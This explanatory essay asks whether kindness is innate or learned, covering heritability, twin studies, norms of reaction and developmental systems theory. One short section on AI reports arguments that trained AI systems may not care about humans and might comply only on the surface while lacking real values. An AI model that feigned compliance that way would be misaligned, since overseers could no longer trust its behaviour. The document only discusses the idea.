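# Is kindness innate or learned? Whether the question is well posed, and what could replace it

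## What are people asking when they ask whether kindness is innate?

People have long disagreed about whether human kindness is inborn or has to be instilled by parents, teachers and communities. This is part of a much older disagreement about which characteristics of a living thing come from its own nature and which come from its surroundings. Among philosophers, rationalists held that the mind has some ideas or principles of its own, while empiricists held that it gets them all from experience. After Darwin, biologists and psychologists took up the argument, writing first about "instincts" and later about "innate" traits. They meant much the same by the two words, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009).

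The psychologist William James listed about forty human instincts in 1890, and by 1921 other writers' lists ranged from two to 110. Some writers believed in a "moral instinct". Knight Dunlap, another psychologist, objected in 1919 that such labels group acts by what the acts achieve. He thought this was harmless as a way of classifying acts, but psychologists went on to treat the categories as things that exist in nature. One of them deduced from a "pugnacious instinct" that there would always be war. Dunlap's objection applies to kindness too, because people usually call an act kind when somebody benefits from it, and acts that benefit somebody need not have a common source.

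### Three meanings of kindness

The plainest meaning of "kindness" is helping behaviour, or acts that benefit another person whatever the actor's motive. Psychologists call such acts "prosocial". Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Developing kind emotions in caring environments* that people perform them out of compassion, but also to follow a norm, win recognition or get something back. Speidel and colleagues reserve the word "kindness" for something narrower, a genuine concern for well-being, which is a motive someone can have without managing to help anybody.

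People may also be asking about values, such as the belief that people ought to help one another. A person may apply this belief to strangers as much as to themselves. Dahl and Paulus (2019), in *From Interest to Obligation*, describe this as a normative stance, in which a person makes the same judgement whether they are the helper, the person helped or an onlooker.

Behaviour, concern and values often travel together, which is why one word does for all of them, but they can come apart. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, imagine someone carrying a traveller's suitcase off a train. The carrier may want to see the traveller on their way. The carrier may equally be planning to run off with the case or hoping for a date, or may be acting out of spite, the traveller having only just got the thing aboard. An onlooker sees the same act each time. Concern,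 for its part, does not always look kind to the person on the receiving end: Dahl and Paulus give the example of a parent who buckles a protesting child into a car seat. They also cite a study of six-year-olds in which the children's empathy and their reasoning about whether helping is good each predicted helping separately. (Biologists have yet another usage. For them an act is "altruistic" if it raises the recipient's chances of survival and lowers the actor's, so insects qualify, and nobody need ask what the insect wanted.)

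An adult drops a spoon, and an eighteen-month-old picks it up and holds it out. Where did this behaviour come from?

The act itself may come from practice. Dahl and Paulus note that it closely resembles the give-and-take games parents play with infants, in which the infant hands over an object and soon gets it back. Praise may also contribute. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* links caregivers' encouragement early in the second year to children's helping, both at the time and later. There is also some reason to doubt that infants are trying to be useful at all. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* (Paulus, 2019) repeats an observation from earlier work that the same infants who put laundry into a box may soon take it out again.

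Concern could have different roots. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, but not when they hear other sounds of the same loudness or recordings of their own crying. Jensen and colleagues treat this as a foundation for empathy but not as concern, because a baby who merely catches another's distress is motivated only to calm itself. They suggest that a "possibly innate" sensitivity to other people's needs must be added before empathy leads to help.

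Researchers disagree about whether the toddler with the spoon has any such concern. In one of Paulus's tasks, two adults reached for a fallen drumstick, and one had more drumsticks right beside her. Across six tasks like this, children of three and a half more often helped the adult who really needed it, while children of one and a half showed no such preference. That fits the view that toddlers hand things back because they enjoy the exchange. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because in every task most of the younger children helped nobody, and a preference is hard to detect in so few acts.

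According to Dahl and Paulus, the belief that one *ought* to pick up what other people drop begins in the preschool years, so toddlers probably do not have it yet. Children may learn this belief from adults. Jensen and colleagues remark that children might help simply because adults have taught them to, just as they eat with a fork. Or children may work the value out for themselves from the helping and harming they encounter.

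A child could learn to act kindly from a game, feel concern for others without being taught, and learn to value kindness from their family. Anyone asking whether that child's kindness is innate would first have to say whether they mean the act, the concern or the value.

### Innate, learned, and some words from biology

In ordinary speech, people understand "innate" largely by contrast with its opposite. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, start from the *Oxford English Dictionary* definition, which describes an innate trait roughly as existing in a person from birth, part of the original constitution, and opposed to acquired. Learned traits are the standard example of traits that aren't innate. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of what US adults think about children's minds, also ties innateness to timing. It assumes that people consider an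 ability innate if they think newborns largely have it, and in some sense learned if they think it develops slowly over years.

The psychologist Daniel Nettle thinks the contrast grew out of two practical sets of intuitions, one for finding out about animals and another for managing our dealings with each other. On his account, "innate" belongs to the first set. He tested the idea on 1,008 UK adults in five studies. *Innateness is for animals* (Nettle, 2023) reports that how innate people judged a human capacity to be could be predicted almost perfectly from how far they thought other animals had it too. If that is right, a person who says kindness is innate may be expressing an opinion about dogs and chimpanzees and saying very little about infants.

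Other researchers have found that several features lead people to call a trait innate. The philosopher Paul Griffiths and his colleagues described various birdsongs to people without special training and asked whether each song was innate. People were more likely to say yes if the song developed regardless of the bird's surroundings, if the whole species sang it or, to a smaller degree, if it served a purpose. Each feature affected the answers independently. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels put the same questions to scientists and got similar answers, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that their sample was fairly small.

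Biologists have more precise terms for parts of this. An organism's *genotype* is the set of genes it carries. Its *phenotype* is the physical and behavioural traits it ends up with, such as a child's height or habit of handing back spoons. *Development* is the process that produces the phenotype, starting in the embryo and continuing long after birth. An *adaptation* is a trait that a species has because natural selection favoured it for a particular effect.

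Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), used calluses to distinguish what a species inherits from what an individual acquires. Ostriches hatch with calluses at the pressure points on their legs. Nothing has rubbed there yet, so natural selection must have produced them. A woman with calluses on her palms got them from using her hands. Evolution presumably contributed to those too, by giving her skin that thickens under friction, but it did not determine where they would form.

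In 1991 Patrick Bateson, an ethologist at Cambridge and the co-author of Mameli's paper, counted at least six meanings of "innate". Someone who says that kindness is innate may therefore mean that newborns show it, that genetic differences make some people kinder than others, that natural selection favoured it, that it stays the same throughout development, that all humans have it, or that nobody has to learn it.

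These are different claims, and some of them are hard to reconcile. If all humans were equally kind, there would be no difference in kindness for genes to explain. A trait can also meet one of Bateson's descriptions but not others, as the human smile does. Mameli and Bateson note that it appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week of life, so it is typical of the species but absent at birth. They add that company and culture then change it a good deal.

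Bateson's main complaint was that people find evidence for one meaning of "innate" and then assume another. For example, a psychologist might show that very young infants have some trait, call it innate, and then conclude that upbringing can do little to change it. Bateson's own research on imprinting, the process by which young birds form an attachment to a parent, showed that traits that appear very early in life can depend heavily on particular experiences. Even a trait present at birth may be learned, because some learning happens in the womb.

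A trait that is not learned can still be affected by the environment. Learning is a psychological process. Theorists disagree about its boundaries, but the usual examples are conditioning, imitation and inference from what one perceives. The environment can also change an organism in many ways that involve no learning. In some species of turtle, eggs that incubate above about 30 °C produce females and cooler eggs produce males. A bee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on what the other bees feed it. The paper *Innateness* borrows the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a pill that could give people a language. Anyone who swallowed it would acquire the language without learning it.

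Kindness, too, can depend on the environment without being learned. Mameli and Bateson mention "acquired sociopathy", a set of emotional and cognitive dispositions that can follow damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The damage may come from a tumour or an accident, neither of which involves learning. Or suppose, for illustration, that something in a mother's diet during pregnancy altered how readily her child later responded to crying. A researcher might correctly rule out teaching, imitation and praise, and conclude that the child's responsiveness was in its genes. That conclusion would be wrong, because learned traits are not the only ones that depend on the environment. Many traits that nobody learns depend heavily on it too.

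### Why people ask it about machines

The question came up in artificial intelligence because people want AI systems to be kind, and the obvious model is how humans become kind. Some argue that kindness needs machinery that evolution built into humans and that machines lack. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents kindness as contingent on human biology and ancestry. In the essay *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares ties it to details as specific as the slow firing of human neurons. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue about artificial general intelligence, the writer Scott Alexander raised the related possibility that evolution disposes children to take reward and punishment as moral lessons, while a mind without that disposition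 would comply only on the surface. Others look to upbringing or to data. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2017) asks whether parenting, which already works on one kind of unfamiliar intelligence, children, could work on robots. Some also hope that a system will come to care about people, at least a little, because the text it trains on contains so many human ideas about caring, but *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that it probably would not.

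The question of whether kindness is innate or learned may be badly formed, in which case neither answer is available. Both camps rely on an answer about children to draw conclusions about machines. One argues that if kindness is built in, machines will not have it unless someone builds it in again. The other argues that if children learn it, perhaps machines can too. In *Behaviour, Development and Evolution*, Bateson (2017) writes that the division of behaviour into innate and learned is "neither valid nor helpful", and attributes its survival partly to folk psychology and partly to dichotomies being easy to remember. He denies that development contains two separable processes, one that produces the fixed features of a species and another that produces differences through education and experience. The wording is also ambiguous. Three meanings of "kindness" and six of "innate" make eighteen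 questions, and there is no obvious reason why they should all have the same answer. Some of them may be well posed. For example, a psychologist could test whether toddlers hand back spoons only after somebody has praised them for it.

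## Why does "it takes both genes and environment" not settle the matter?

The usual answer to whether kindness is innate or learned is that it takes both genes and environment. This view, called interactionism, holds that every trait results from genetic and environmental causes acting together. Hardly anyone disputes it. A fertilised egg needs genes, oxygen and food to grow into a child at all. Some theorists go further and deny that genes have a privileged role among these causes, but their opponents also accept that development needs both.

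The view is also old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William James and several other psychologists of the 1890s were already working on models in which learned and hereditary factors interact. James thought that most instincts exist to start habits and then fade away. In the 1920s the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo cited embryo research showing that germ cells do not act independently of their surroundings, and he concluded that no experiment could identify a hereditary trait. About two decades later, critics of the ethologists' idea of innateness repeated many of the same objections.

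The argument continues partly because every trait takes both genes and environment, so saying this about kindness doesn't distinguish it from any other trait. It doesn't tell us, for example, whether toddlers would hand back spoons without ever hearing praise. Philosophers have proposed other explanations for why the argument continues. Some suggest that scientists in different fields are explaining different things and mistake this for a disagreement. Others suggest that the scientists do disagree, about whether people acquire certain abilities through specialised or general learning mechanisms. Still others blame the ambiguity of the word "innate".

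People who agree that genes and environment both matter tend to ask next how much each one matters. They may be asking about one child's kindness or about differences in kindness between children, and it is easy to confuse the two.

### Dividing up one child's kindness

Suppose a four-year-old girl is unusually helpful. How much of her helpfulness comes from her genes?

Elliott Sober has argued that nobody can separately weigh the genetic and environmental contributions to a single individual's trait. A corn plant would have no height without its genes and none without water, so there is no sensible way to credit 120 centimetres to its genes and 80 to the water. Breeders do routinely try to separate nature from nurture when they ask what makes corn grow tall or cows give more milk, as Sober (2012) notes in *Separating Nature and Nurture*, but they can compare many plants or many cows.

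The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar point in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, reprinted 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volume of mortar against the volume of brick. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to split a man's height into inches due to his genes and inches due to his environment. Northcott, in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes this conclusion as widely accepted for single cases, and adds that in a population one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation than the other.

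So researchers usually ask instead how far differences between people are associated with differences in genes, and how far with differences in environment. The standard tool is a statistical method called analysis of variance. Lewontin accepted the arithmetic but objected that researchers had changed what they were studying, almost without noticing, and then read the results as if they were about causes in general.

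### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction*, the curve showing the outcome one genotype produces in each of a range of environments. An example with invented numbers shows why.

In a hypothetical town, children of genotype A perform 3 helping acts a week if they grow up in a harsh home and 8 if they grow up in a warm one. Children of genotype B perform 5 in a harsh home and 6 in a warm one. The town has equal numbers of all four kinds of child, so the average is 5.5 acts a week.

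The analysis of variance splits each child's distance from that average into parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is the child's own score and μ is the town's average. G is the average score of everybody with the child's genotype, and E is the average score of everybody in the same kind of home. GE, the interaction, is what remains for that combination of genotype and home after accounting for the separate effects of each. The last term, e, covers measurement error and accidents, which the example leaves out. An A child in a harsh home is 2.5 acts below average. Genotype accounts for none of this, because A children and B children both average 5.5. The harsh home accounts for 1.5, since children in harsh homes average 4, and the remaining 1 is interaction.

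Squaring these parts and averaging them over the town gives a total variance of 3.25. The environment's share is 69% and the interaction's is 31%. Genotype's share is zero, even though an A child and a B child in the same kind of home differ by two helping acts a week. The difference runs in opposite directions in the two kinds of home, so it cancels out in the averages.

If the town changes, so do the shares:

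| Who lives in the town | Total variance | Genotype | Environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B; half the homes warm | 3.25 | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Half A, half B; nine homes in ten warm | 1.81 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Half A, half B; every home warm | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half A, half B; every home harsh | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everybody A; half the homes warm | 6.25 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

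Each type of child, A or B, responds to warm and harsh homes the same way in every row. Only the mix of children and homes differs. Lewontin called the analysis of variance "local" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments a population happens to contain. Identical results can also come from different patterns of behavior. Genotype accounts for all the variation in helpfulness both in the town where every home is warm and in the town where every home is harsh, but A children are more helpful in the first and B children in the second.

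Lewontin was writing after a 1969 article on IQ in which the psychologist Arthur Jensen explained genetic variance as the variance that would remain if everybody had the same environment. The invented town shows why that is wrong. Its genetic variance starts at zero, but if every home becomes warm, a variance of 1 remains, all of it genetic. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. If everybody in the town had genotype A, there would be no genetic differences, but the variance would nearly double because A children are more sensitive to their homes.

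The example was constructed so that the two norms of reaction cross, which produces the most dramatic results. If B children performed 5 acts in a harsh home and 10 in a warm one, a warm home would add five acts for both genotypes, and genotype B would add two in both homes. Geneticists call such effects additive. Lewontin accepted that an analysis of variance can reveal how genes and environment work in that special case, since effects measured in one population would hold in another, though the percentages would still change with the mix of homes. He objected to people assuming additivity for its simplicity, or because they found little interaction within a narrow range of environments.

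Real norms of reaction can cross. Macmillan's *The norm of reaction concept* illustrates a classic experiment in which botanists took three cuttings from each of seven plants and grew them at three elevations. The plant that was tallest at sea level was also tallest high in the mountains, but it was one of the shortest at the middle elevation. Lewontin plotted how fruit-fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome fared at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at every temperature, but most varied with temperature, and their curves often crossed.

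Nobody has curves like these for children's helping. To draw them, researchers would have to raise children with the same genotype in many kinds of home, and a pair of identical twins can be raised in two at most. We therefore do not know whether the reaction norms for human kindness cross, run roughly parallel or have some other pattern.

### What heritability measures

*Heritability* is the share of a trait's variation within one population that is associated with genetic differences. Geneticists define it as the genetic variance divided by the total variance. The genotype column in the table above shows this figure.

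A heritable trait is not the same as an innate one, though people often take a high heritability to mean that a trait is innate, because the word sounds like "inherited". A trait can be innate without being heritable. Almost everybody is born with one head, and people would call that innate in nearly any sense of the word. But the number of heads hardly varies, so genetic differences have almost no variation to account for, and having one head is not heritable in this sense.

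The mismatch also runs the other way. Lewontin describes a causal path in which a person's genes affect their skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the discrimination lowers the person's income. An analysis of variance would show economic success as heritable, although employers could break the link by hiring fairly. High heritability also doesn't make a trait hard to change. Even a trait with a heritability of 100% might change entirely after a simple change in the environment. For example, children with phenylketonuria, an inborn error of metabolism, cannot process one amino acid normally, but they avoid most of the damage to their brains if they keep to a special diet.

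Many claims that a trait is "largely genetic" rest on heritability estimates, and the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat observes that the people making them rarely specify what kind of causation they mean. This also needs to be specified when the psychologist Geoffrey Miller cites heritability against shard theory, an account of how people learn their values.

### Twin studies of prosocial children

Most estimates of the heritability of kindness come from twin studies. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in how helpful they are than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the difference to genes. They attribute any remaining resemblance to the *shared environment*, meaning whatever else makes twins alike. They assign differences between identical twins to the *non-shared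 environment*, a category that includes measurement error.

In the simplest version of the calculation, the correlation between identical twins should equal the heritability plus the effect of the shared environment. The correlation between fraternal twins should equal half the heritability plus the same shared effect. Subtracting the second correlation from the first and doubling the result gives the heritability. This assumes that genetic effects are additive and that people do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

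The psychologist Ariel Knafo-Noam, who published earlier work as Ariel Knafo, has led or co-written many of the studies of children. The largest, *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (Knafo and Plomin, 2006), followed twins from age two to seven. *Heritability of children's prosocial behavior and differential susceptibility to parenting* (Knafo, Israel and Ebstein, 2011) reports an experiment with younger children that recorded both the help they gave when asked and the help they volunteered. *The prosocial personality and its facets* (Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2015) uses a 21-item questionnaire given to mothers in Israel. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* (Hur and Rushton, 2007) covers a non-Western sample of twins in South Korea.

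| Study | Twin pairs | Age | Measure | Genetic | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knafo and Plomin | 9,424 | 2 | Parents' ratings | 32% | 47% |
| Knafo and Plomin | 9,424 | 7 | Parents' ratings | 61% | 3% |
| Hur and Rushton | 514 | 2 to 9 | Mothers' ratings | 55% | None in the best model |
| Knafo and colleagues | 168 | About 3½ | Two kinds of helping in an experiment, and mothers' ratings | 34–53% | None |
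| Knafo-Noam and colleagues | 183 (165 in the genetic analysis) | 7 | Mothers' ratings | 44–76% | None, except 35% for one facet |

The two rows from Knafo and Plomin are a problem for the view that heritability measures innateness. The children had the same genes at seven as at two, but the pattern of differences between them changed, and the genetic share almost doubled. If heritability measured how far kindness is inborn, their kindness would have become more inborn as they grew up.

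In the Israeli study, Knafo-Noam and colleagues used the mothers' answers to distinguish five facets: sharing, helping, empathic concern, social concern and "kindness", by which they meant a positive outlook on other people, including pleasure in their good moods. For this narrow sort of kindness, identical twins correlated at 0.81 and fraternal twins at 0.60. The simple formula gives a heritability of 42% and a shared-environment effect of 39%. The paper's statistical model gives 47% and 35%, although with so few twins the heritability could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 75%.

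Sharing shows a different pattern, with identical twins correlating at 0.72 and fraternal twins at only 0.19. The simple formula then puts heritability at 106%, which is impossible. Knafo-Noam and colleagues suspect non-additive effects, in which particular combinations of gene variants matter, which would fit because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few. Another possibility is that mothers exaggerate the contrast between fraternal twins ("she's the generous one").

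They also found that children who scored high on one facet tended to score high on the others. A single underlying factor fitted the data well, and its heritability was 69%. This might mean some children are genetically disposed to be kinder. But all of a child's ratings came from the same mother, and a mother who thinks well of her child may rate everything the child does favourably. They acknowledge that this could account for part of the pattern.

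Estimates of genetic effects call for caution because they vary with the method used. *Parental and Genetic Contributions to Prosocial Behavior During Childhood*, a review chapter, reports larger genetic effects in parents' questionnaires than in observations. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* cites an experiment that gave children aged seven to nine the chance to compensate someone and found no significant influence of genes or the shared environment. A parent's rating summarises a child's conduct over months, while an experiment captures one occasion, so the two may measure different things.

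Researchers also disagree about which parts of kindness are heritable. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, recent research has found genetic contributions to empathic concern and comforting, but none to sharing, cooperation and helping. Yet sharing had a heritability of 67% in the Israeli mothers' ratings. Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, pooled twin studies and found that sharing other people's emotions is more heritable than understanding them. When researchers watched 409 pairs of toddlers react to adults who pretended to be in pain, toddlers with more empathy also helped more, but *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* attributes this link mainly to the environment. So it would be unwise to infer the heritability of helping from that of concern, or the reverse.

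The newest evidence comes from people's DNA and does not rely on twins. In *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2026) combined data from 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people per trait. They looked for genetic variants associated with differences in personality, including agreeableness, the standard trait closest to kindness. According to Nature Asia, the common variants they measured were associated with between 7.4% and 10.6% of the variation, depending on the trait.

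Twin studies usually put the heritability of personality at about 50%, which is higher than genome studies find. In Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*, researcher Michel Nivard offers reasons for the gap. Genome studies may miss very rare variants, which would make their estimates somewhat too low. Twins may also rate themselves as alike for reasons unrelated to genes, which would make the twin estimates too high.

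### What the estimates can establish

Lewontin thought the analysis of variance had only two legitimate uses in human genetics: predicting how fast selection could change a population and, in some cases, reconstructing past selection. He considered neither pressing and wanted researchers to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities", which seems too harsh.

Parents consistently describe identical twins as more alike than fraternal twins. Anyone who believes that children differ in kindness purely because their families raise them differently has to explain this. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams adds that adopted children resemble their biological parents more than their adoptive ones in psychological traits generally. Adoption studies rest on different assumptions from twin studies, so a flaw in one design is unlikely to account for both results.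 In genome research, Nivard and his colleagues found that genetic variants had the same effects within families as among unrelated people, so the associations are hard to dismiss as by-products of growing up in different families. Genetic differences do contribute to personality differences in the populations studied, though the size of the contribution is uncertain.

This matters for research on upbringing. Suppose affectionate parents tend to have helpful children. The affection may have made the children helpful, parents and children may share genes that dispose them to both affection and helpfulness, or helpful children may be easier to show affection to. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by surveying one child per family. Twin studies can help because identical twins have the same genes, so differences in how they turn out point to their environments. *Nature vs Nurture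 Parenting Scores a Win* describes a British twin study led by Jasmin Wertz in which warm parenting in childhood predicted slightly greater agreeableness at eighteen.

The near-absence of shared-environment effects by the age of seven does not show that parents make no difference. Knafo-Noam and colleagues point out that parents may treat twins differently, and that the same treatment may affect genetically different children differently, so good parenting need not make siblings alike. If a child's genetically influenced behaviour provokes a certain kind of parenting, any effect of that parenting counts towards heritability. Nivard told Live Science that his team had basically ruled out any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality. The within-family comparison can rule out that the variants in the study work through the parents' behaviour, but it is much weaker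 evidence about parental behaviour unrelated to those variants. Wertz's result suggests that some of that behaviour matters.

Researchers have also found signs that estimates for prosocial behaviour are local in Lewontin's sense. Hur, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Family Cohesion Moderates Environmental Influences on Prosocial Behavior*, studied adolescent twins in Nigeria and found that the environmental influences varied with how close-knit the twins felt their families were. A single percentage for all Nigerian adolescents, or for all humans, would hide this variation.

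### The DRD4 gene and parenting

If the same home can affect two children differently, researchers want to know which genes are responsible. Knafo, Israel and Ebstein thought they had found one in DRD4, the gene for a receptor that responds to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Part of the gene is a repeated sequence, and some people carry a version with seven repeats.

In their experiment with children of about three and a half, Knafo and colleagues found no significant correlation between how prosocial the children were and their mothers' positivity, negativity or use of unexplained punishment. They then separated 167 children by whether they carried the seven-repeat version. Among carriers, more positive mothers rated their children as more prosocial, and children whose mothers punished them without explanation volunteered more help. The other children showed neither pattern.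 Knafo and colleagues concluded that carriers are more sensitive to how their parents treat them, much as the invented A children are more sensitive to their homes.

The result for punishment is a reason for caution, since few people would have predicted that unexplained punishment goes with more spontaneous helping. Chance could also explain some of the findings. Three measures of parenting and three of prosocial behaviour make nine pairings, or eighteen counting carriers and non-carriers separately. At the conventional threshold, about one of the eighteen would come out as significant by chance even if DRD4 had no effect. Dividing 167 children into two groups also left each group small.

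This was a candidate-gene study, in which researchers pick a gene in advance because its biology seems relevant. Critics came to regard such studies as unreliable because small samples and many possible comparisons make false positives likely, and journals have preferred to publish positive results. *The Role of Genetics in the Development of Prosocial Behavior* (2023), a handbook chapter, describes how research has moved from candidate genes to studies of the whole genome. Those studies suggest that thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on personality. If thousands of variants together account for about a tenth of the variation, a typical one accounts for less than 0.01% of it, which is far too little to detect in a sample of 167 children.

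Strictly speaking, this does not refute the claim about DRD4, because genome-wide studies mostly look for a variant's average effect. In the first invented town, genotype had no average effect although it mattered in every home. A gene could similarly change how children respond to parenting and barely show up in such a study. But to show that DRD4 does this, researchers would need a much larger sample and a prediction made in advance. Until someone finds the same pattern that way, the DRD4 result is weak evidence about how any child becomes kind.

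### Partitioning variation and tracing mechanisms

The philosopher James Tabery thinks much of the dispute over nature and nurture comes from a split between two groups of researchers. One group partitions variation, estimating how much of the difference between individuals is associated with genes and how much with environment. The other studies mechanisms, the steps by which an organism develops a trait. Tabery traces the split to the 1930s, when the statistician R. A. Fisher and the biologist Lancelot Hogben disagreed about how seriously to take the interaction of genes and environment.

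The two groups also use the word "interaction" differently. Researchers who partition variation use it for the variation that remains after they have added up the separate effects of genotype and environment. They may be glad to find it small, because their percentages are then easier to interpret. For researchers who trace mechanisms, interaction happens during development, and when two genotypes respond differently to the same home, they want to know why. Both groups can therefore sincerely call themselves interactionists and still disagree. If the norms of reaction in the invented town were parallel, the partitioners would report no interaction, even though every child's helpfulness had developed through genes and environment acting together.

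Tabery does not think that researchers must choose between the two. He sees the causes of variation as the parts of a developmental mechanism that differ between individuals. The partitioners' results can therefore help find those parts, but not the parts that everybody shares, which are often what someone is asking about when they ask whether kindness is innate or learned. If every parent in a population played give-and-take games with their infants, a twin study there would attribute none of the differences in helping to the games, even if no child would have helped without them.

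## What do developmental systems theorists claim, and how far does it go?

Zing-Yang Kuo argued in the 1920s that no experiment could identify a hereditary trait. He also called the study of instincts "finished psychology", because psychologists who had labelled an act instinctive saw nothing left to investigate and stopped looking into what might have happened to the animal early in life. At first Kuo allowed for a few "hereditary action units" that appear early in development. A critic replied that these were instincts under another name, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuo went on to question the whole distinction between inherited and acquired traits.

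He also looked for such early events in cats. In an experiment he published in 1930, 18 of 21 kittens that grew up watching their mothers kill rats became rat killers, compared with 9 of 20 raised alone and 3 of 18 raised with a rat for company. An observer might have decided that cats have an instinct to kill rats after seeing only the first group, or that they are naturally gentle after seeing only the last.

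### The deprivation experiment

Konrad Lorenz and his fellow ethologist Niko Tinbergen revived the concept of instinct in the years around the Second World War. They compared the form of a behaviour across related species, much as an anatomist compares bones. In their early work, they counted a behaviour as innate if its form hardly varied, the whole species showed it, and it developed fully formed in animals raised alone that had never practised it.

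To test whether a behaviour met the last condition, early ethologists used the *deprivation experiment*. They reared an animal without any chance to learn the behaviour and then gave it a suitable stimulus. For example, they might rear a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species sing. If it sang the normal song the following spring, they called the song innate.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in a 1953 paper on Lorenz's theory. One of his examples came from Kuo, who had watched chick embryos through a window in the eggshell. The embryo's head rests on its chest, where the heartbeat rocks it up and down. Later the embryo nods, opens and closes its bill, and swallows fluid. A newly hatched chick pecks at grain even if it has never seen another chick do so, and Lehrman suggested that this pecking grows out of the embryo's movements. If so,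 a chick that has never met another animal has still had experiences that contribute to its pecking.

His general point holds even if he was wrong about pecking. The researcher with the songbird has withheld only the song of other birds. The bird has still had food, warmth, light and the sound of its own voice, and its singing may depend on any of them. So the researcher can conclude that the bird did not need to hear other birds, but not that its song is innate without qualification. Further experiments can add to the list of things the bird did not need, but they can never complete it, because a bird deprived of everything would die.

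The same limit would apply to kindness. If children who had never been praised for helping still helped, we would know that praise isn't necessary. They might still have learned to help in some other way, and we would not know whether they would have helped without playing give-and-take games, or without ever being helped themselves.

The stricter versions of that experiment would be unethical, but the linguist Noam Chomsky thought children's ordinary experience of language already amounted to one. He argued that the speech children hear contains too little evidence to settle which sentences are grammatical, and since they master grammar anyway, they must start with some knowledge of it. It would be hard to make the same argument about helping, because most children receive help many times a day before they ever give any.

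### Lorenz's reply and Tinbergen's concession

In 1965, Lorenz conceded that no trait is innate in itself, and applied the word instead to the information that makes a trait suit its surroundings. An animal's adaptive traits fit its environment, so they contain information about it, just as a key contains information about the lock it fits. Lorenz asked where the animal got this information.

An organism with a trait that fits its environment may have gathered information about that environment during its own life. The water flea *Daphnia pulex*, for example, grows armour if it detects chemical traces of predators as it develops. Or the organism may have inherited the information from ancestors that natural selection had already tested. The sickle-cell gene variant is harmful in two copies and survives in a population only because one copy protects against malaria, so anyone who carries it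 probably has ancestors who lived with malaria. Lorenz called a trait innate to the extent that inherited information explains its fit to the environment.

This makes the deprivation experiment more useful. If a bird that has heard no other bird produces the song its own species responds to, its surroundings can't have supplied the match. Lorenz's question also reveals a gap in the explanation of the chick's pecking. Songbird embryos have beating hearts too, yet their hatchlings gape for food and do not peck. The heartbeat may help explain how the pecking movement starts, but not why chicks end up with a movement that suits birds that eat grain off the ground.

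Tinbergen conceded more, and by 1963 he regarded calling behaviour "innate" as "heuristically harmful", meaning that it discouraged useful research. He agreed with Lehrman that researchers should state the result of a deprivation experiment negatively, as showing which part of the environment had no influence. His students mostly stopped asking how far behaviour develops independently of the environment and began to study what it is for.

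### Inheritance, control and information

Developmental systems theorists reject Lorenz's assumption that inherited information must be in the genome. The psychologist Susan Oyama set out much of the theory in her 1985 book *The Ontogeny of Information*. Paul Griffiths, the philosopher behind the birdsong survey, developed it further in the 1990s with the psychologist Russell Gray.

Developmental systems theorists hold that offspring inherit a great deal besides DNA. A fertilised egg comes with cytoplasm (the material around its nucleus) and often with a nest, parents, a certain kind of food and other members of its species. Griffiths and Gray call these *developmental resources*. A resource counts as inherited if it reliably turns up in each generation and helps to rebuild the life cycle. Development also produces resources, since each stage creates the conditions for the next.

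On this view, control is spread over the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* (2015) contains an example that illustrates this, though it doesn't use the example to defend the theory. About three hours after fertilisation, a fruit-fly embryo has 14 units that will become segments. A protein called Engrailed builds up in part of each unit and triggers the production of a signal, Hedgehog. Hedgehog leads to the production of a second signal, Wingless, which keeps both Engrailed and Hedgehog going. The boundaries between segments last because this loop sustains itself, so it would be odd to say that any one of the three controls the process.

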